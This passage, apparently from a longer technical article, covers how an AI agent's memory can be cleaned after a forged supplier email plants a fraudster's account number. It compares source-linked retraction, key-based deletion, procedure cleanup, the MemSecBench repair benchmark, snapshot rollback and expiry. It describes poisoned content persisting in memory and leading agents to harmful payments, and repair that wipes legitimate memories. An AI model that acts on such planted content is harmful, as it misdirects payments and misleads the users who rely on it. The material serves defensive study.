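Retraction can reach all four entries only if the store links them to the email. At the end of each run of the back-office test, Motwani retracted every document that had carried a planted item. Without recorded sources, the retraction removed nothing. Between 67% and 93% of the stored planted items survived, depending on the model, and newer values had already overwritten the rest. With recorded sources, no planted item survived.

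Motwani didn't measure how much legitimate memory the retraction removed. The loss could be considerable, because the test system recorded sources by session. If the agent read the forged email and then noted an honest supplier's details in the same session, retracting the email would remove those details too.

The system has to record the links when it writes an entry, since later rewriting can remove every trace of the source from the text. Ameur and colleagues link each new entry to everything in the model's context window at that moment. The email's recorded descendants then include everything it could have influenced through the store. When they linked each entry only to the three most similar items in the window, the topics of 13 of the 71 secrets survived.

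Complete links make retraction expensive. If a user withdraws a random share *p* of all messages, an entry that depends on *f* messages survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

If each message has a 1% chance of being withdrawn (*p* = 1%), an entry that depends on four messages survives 96% of the time, and one that depends on 180 survives 16%. When the Qwen model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, withdrawing 1% of the messages removed 73.0% of the derived memories, compared with 3.8% when it wrote from four messages at a time. The bookkeeping agent should therefore write a separate entry for each email instead of summarising a day's mail.

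A system can also rewrite the lost entries from the remaining sources. In a smaller test with a Llama model, withdrawing 1% of the messages lowered a score for correct answers from 28.5 to 16.1, and rewriting the lost entries raised it to 26.9. Rewriting requires a model call for each affected session, and the original messages must still be available.

Ameur and colleagues built a system, LinEra, that carries out retraction through encryption. It computes the key for each derived entry from the keys of its sources:

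key(entry) = H(keys of its sources, a secret for this entry)

H is a function that nobody can compute without all of its inputs. Destroying the email's key therefore makes the note, the summary and the procedure unreadable, even in old backups, and the system doesn't have to find them first. This suits someone who wants a private message erased for good. The bookkeeping company may need these entries as evidence for its bank or insurer, so it would do better to move them to an archive the agent can't read.

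Even complete links cover only the retracted source. If the fraudster also sent a payment reminder with the same number, the company has to retract that as well.

### Saved procedures and shared entries

A false step in a procedure can spread to later procedures, because the agent may have the old one in its context when it writes a new one. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent saved procedures over five rounds of computer tasks, with no attacker involved. Its success rate peaked at 62.3% in the third round and fell to 50.0% by the fifth. Removing the eight original faulty procedures recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 lost percentage points, and also removing the later procedures derived from them recovered 6.7.

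Shang and colleagues conclude that cleaning up afterwards can't replace checking a procedure before the agent uses it. Their figures are weak evidence for this, because they come from only 50 tasks and the uncertainty around each success rate is about 30 points wide. One of their cases shows more clearly how cleanup can fail. A faulty procedure for handling conflicting code edits had led to two others, which kept causing failures after the researchers removed the original. They also point out that existing libraries of procedures don't record what the agent had in view when it wrote each one.

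The company wouldn't want to lose the whole supplier summary, because its payment terms came from the owner. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair that follows the links from a faulty memory to later plans and actions, keeps whatever has independent support, and reruns only the affected steps. This repair would keep the payment terms if the system had linked them to the owner's message. It would leave part of the forgery in place if a link were missing, and remove sound content if a link were false. Lin and colleagues describe a system for procedures that links each field to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system hides the procedure from searches until it is repaired.

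### How much harmless memory repair removes

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) follows planted content through its storage, its consequences and its repair. Its example is a supplier's document that gives temporary payment instructions valid until 30 June. The agent stores the instructions without the end date and pays a July invoice into an obsolete account, unless the user has the entry removed first.

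The benchmark has 310 cases, which the researchers ran on 24 combinations of two agents, four memory systems and three models. First, the agent encounters the planted content during an ordinary task and may store it. The test then continues from two copies of the poisoned store. In one, the agent gets a normal task in which the content could cause harm. In the other, it gets a general request, which doesn't identify the planted entry, to compare its memory with reliable files and correct or delete only what is unsafe.

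On average, the planted content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases and led to the harmful result in 50.3%. When it had stayed in memory, repair removed it in 86.3% of cases, kept all the harmless memories the case required in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In about 30% of cases, the agent removed the planted content but lost something it should have kept. A single lost memory counts as a failure, so these figures don't give the share of harmless entries that repair removed.

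The share of fully successful repairs depended heavily on the agent software. With the memory system A-MEM and the model GPT-5.5, it was 93% on OpenClaw and 24% on Hermes. Chen and colleagues ran each case once per combination and judged the results with a language model that agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time. The agents had to find the bad entries by comparing content, so the losses don't show what a system with recorded sources would remove.

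### Restoring a snapshot

Rollback needs only a saved copy of the store and the date of the email, not links between entries. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and lets a user ask in ordinary language to restore an earlier version. On questions and summaries after a rollback, it scored about 10 percentage points higher than the best alternative that didn't restore snapshots.

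The company would have to choose a snapshot from before the March email. One from 1 April, just before the payment, would still contain the note. An early snapshot can also bring back things the company has since removed. If the owner withdrew the agent's permission to pay another supplier in April, a copy from early March would restore that permission. Lin and colleagues therefore require

restored store = P(store at time *t*)

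where P applies every deletion and withdrawal of access that is in force today. They also describe a method that restores the state before the bad input and reruns the later work without it. This keeps more of what the agent has learned since, but it requires conditions under which the rerun is repeatable.

### Expiry

A company that hasn't discovered a forgery can't withdraw it, but it can set untrusted entries to expire. In Motwani's test, they expired after 20 sessions, which limits how long a planted item can stay in the store. Expiry is weaker than retraction because it depends only on age, so a forged account number stays usable until the deadline, when true ones of the same age are lost too. As a result, even with no attacker, three models that otherwise never lacked a needed detail lacked one for 1% to 4% of requests.

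The time limit also has to cover what the agent writes. When Motwani applied expiry only to word-for-word tool output, the results did not change for any model, because the agent's own notes stayed in the store. If each payment record started a new time limit, the bookkeeping agent would renew the fraudster's number every month.

### Payments already made

Cleaning the store doesn't recover the April payment. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* repairs only what the agent itself maintains, and notes that rerunning a tool with outside effects requires a way to reset or compensate for them. Without one, rerunning April's work could pay the invoice a second time. The company has to ask its bank to recall the money. To do that, it needs the payment record, which a full retraction would delete. It should also have the payment program refuse payments to the fraudster's account before anyone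 starts cleaning the store, because that rule still works if the clean-up misses a copy of the bad content.
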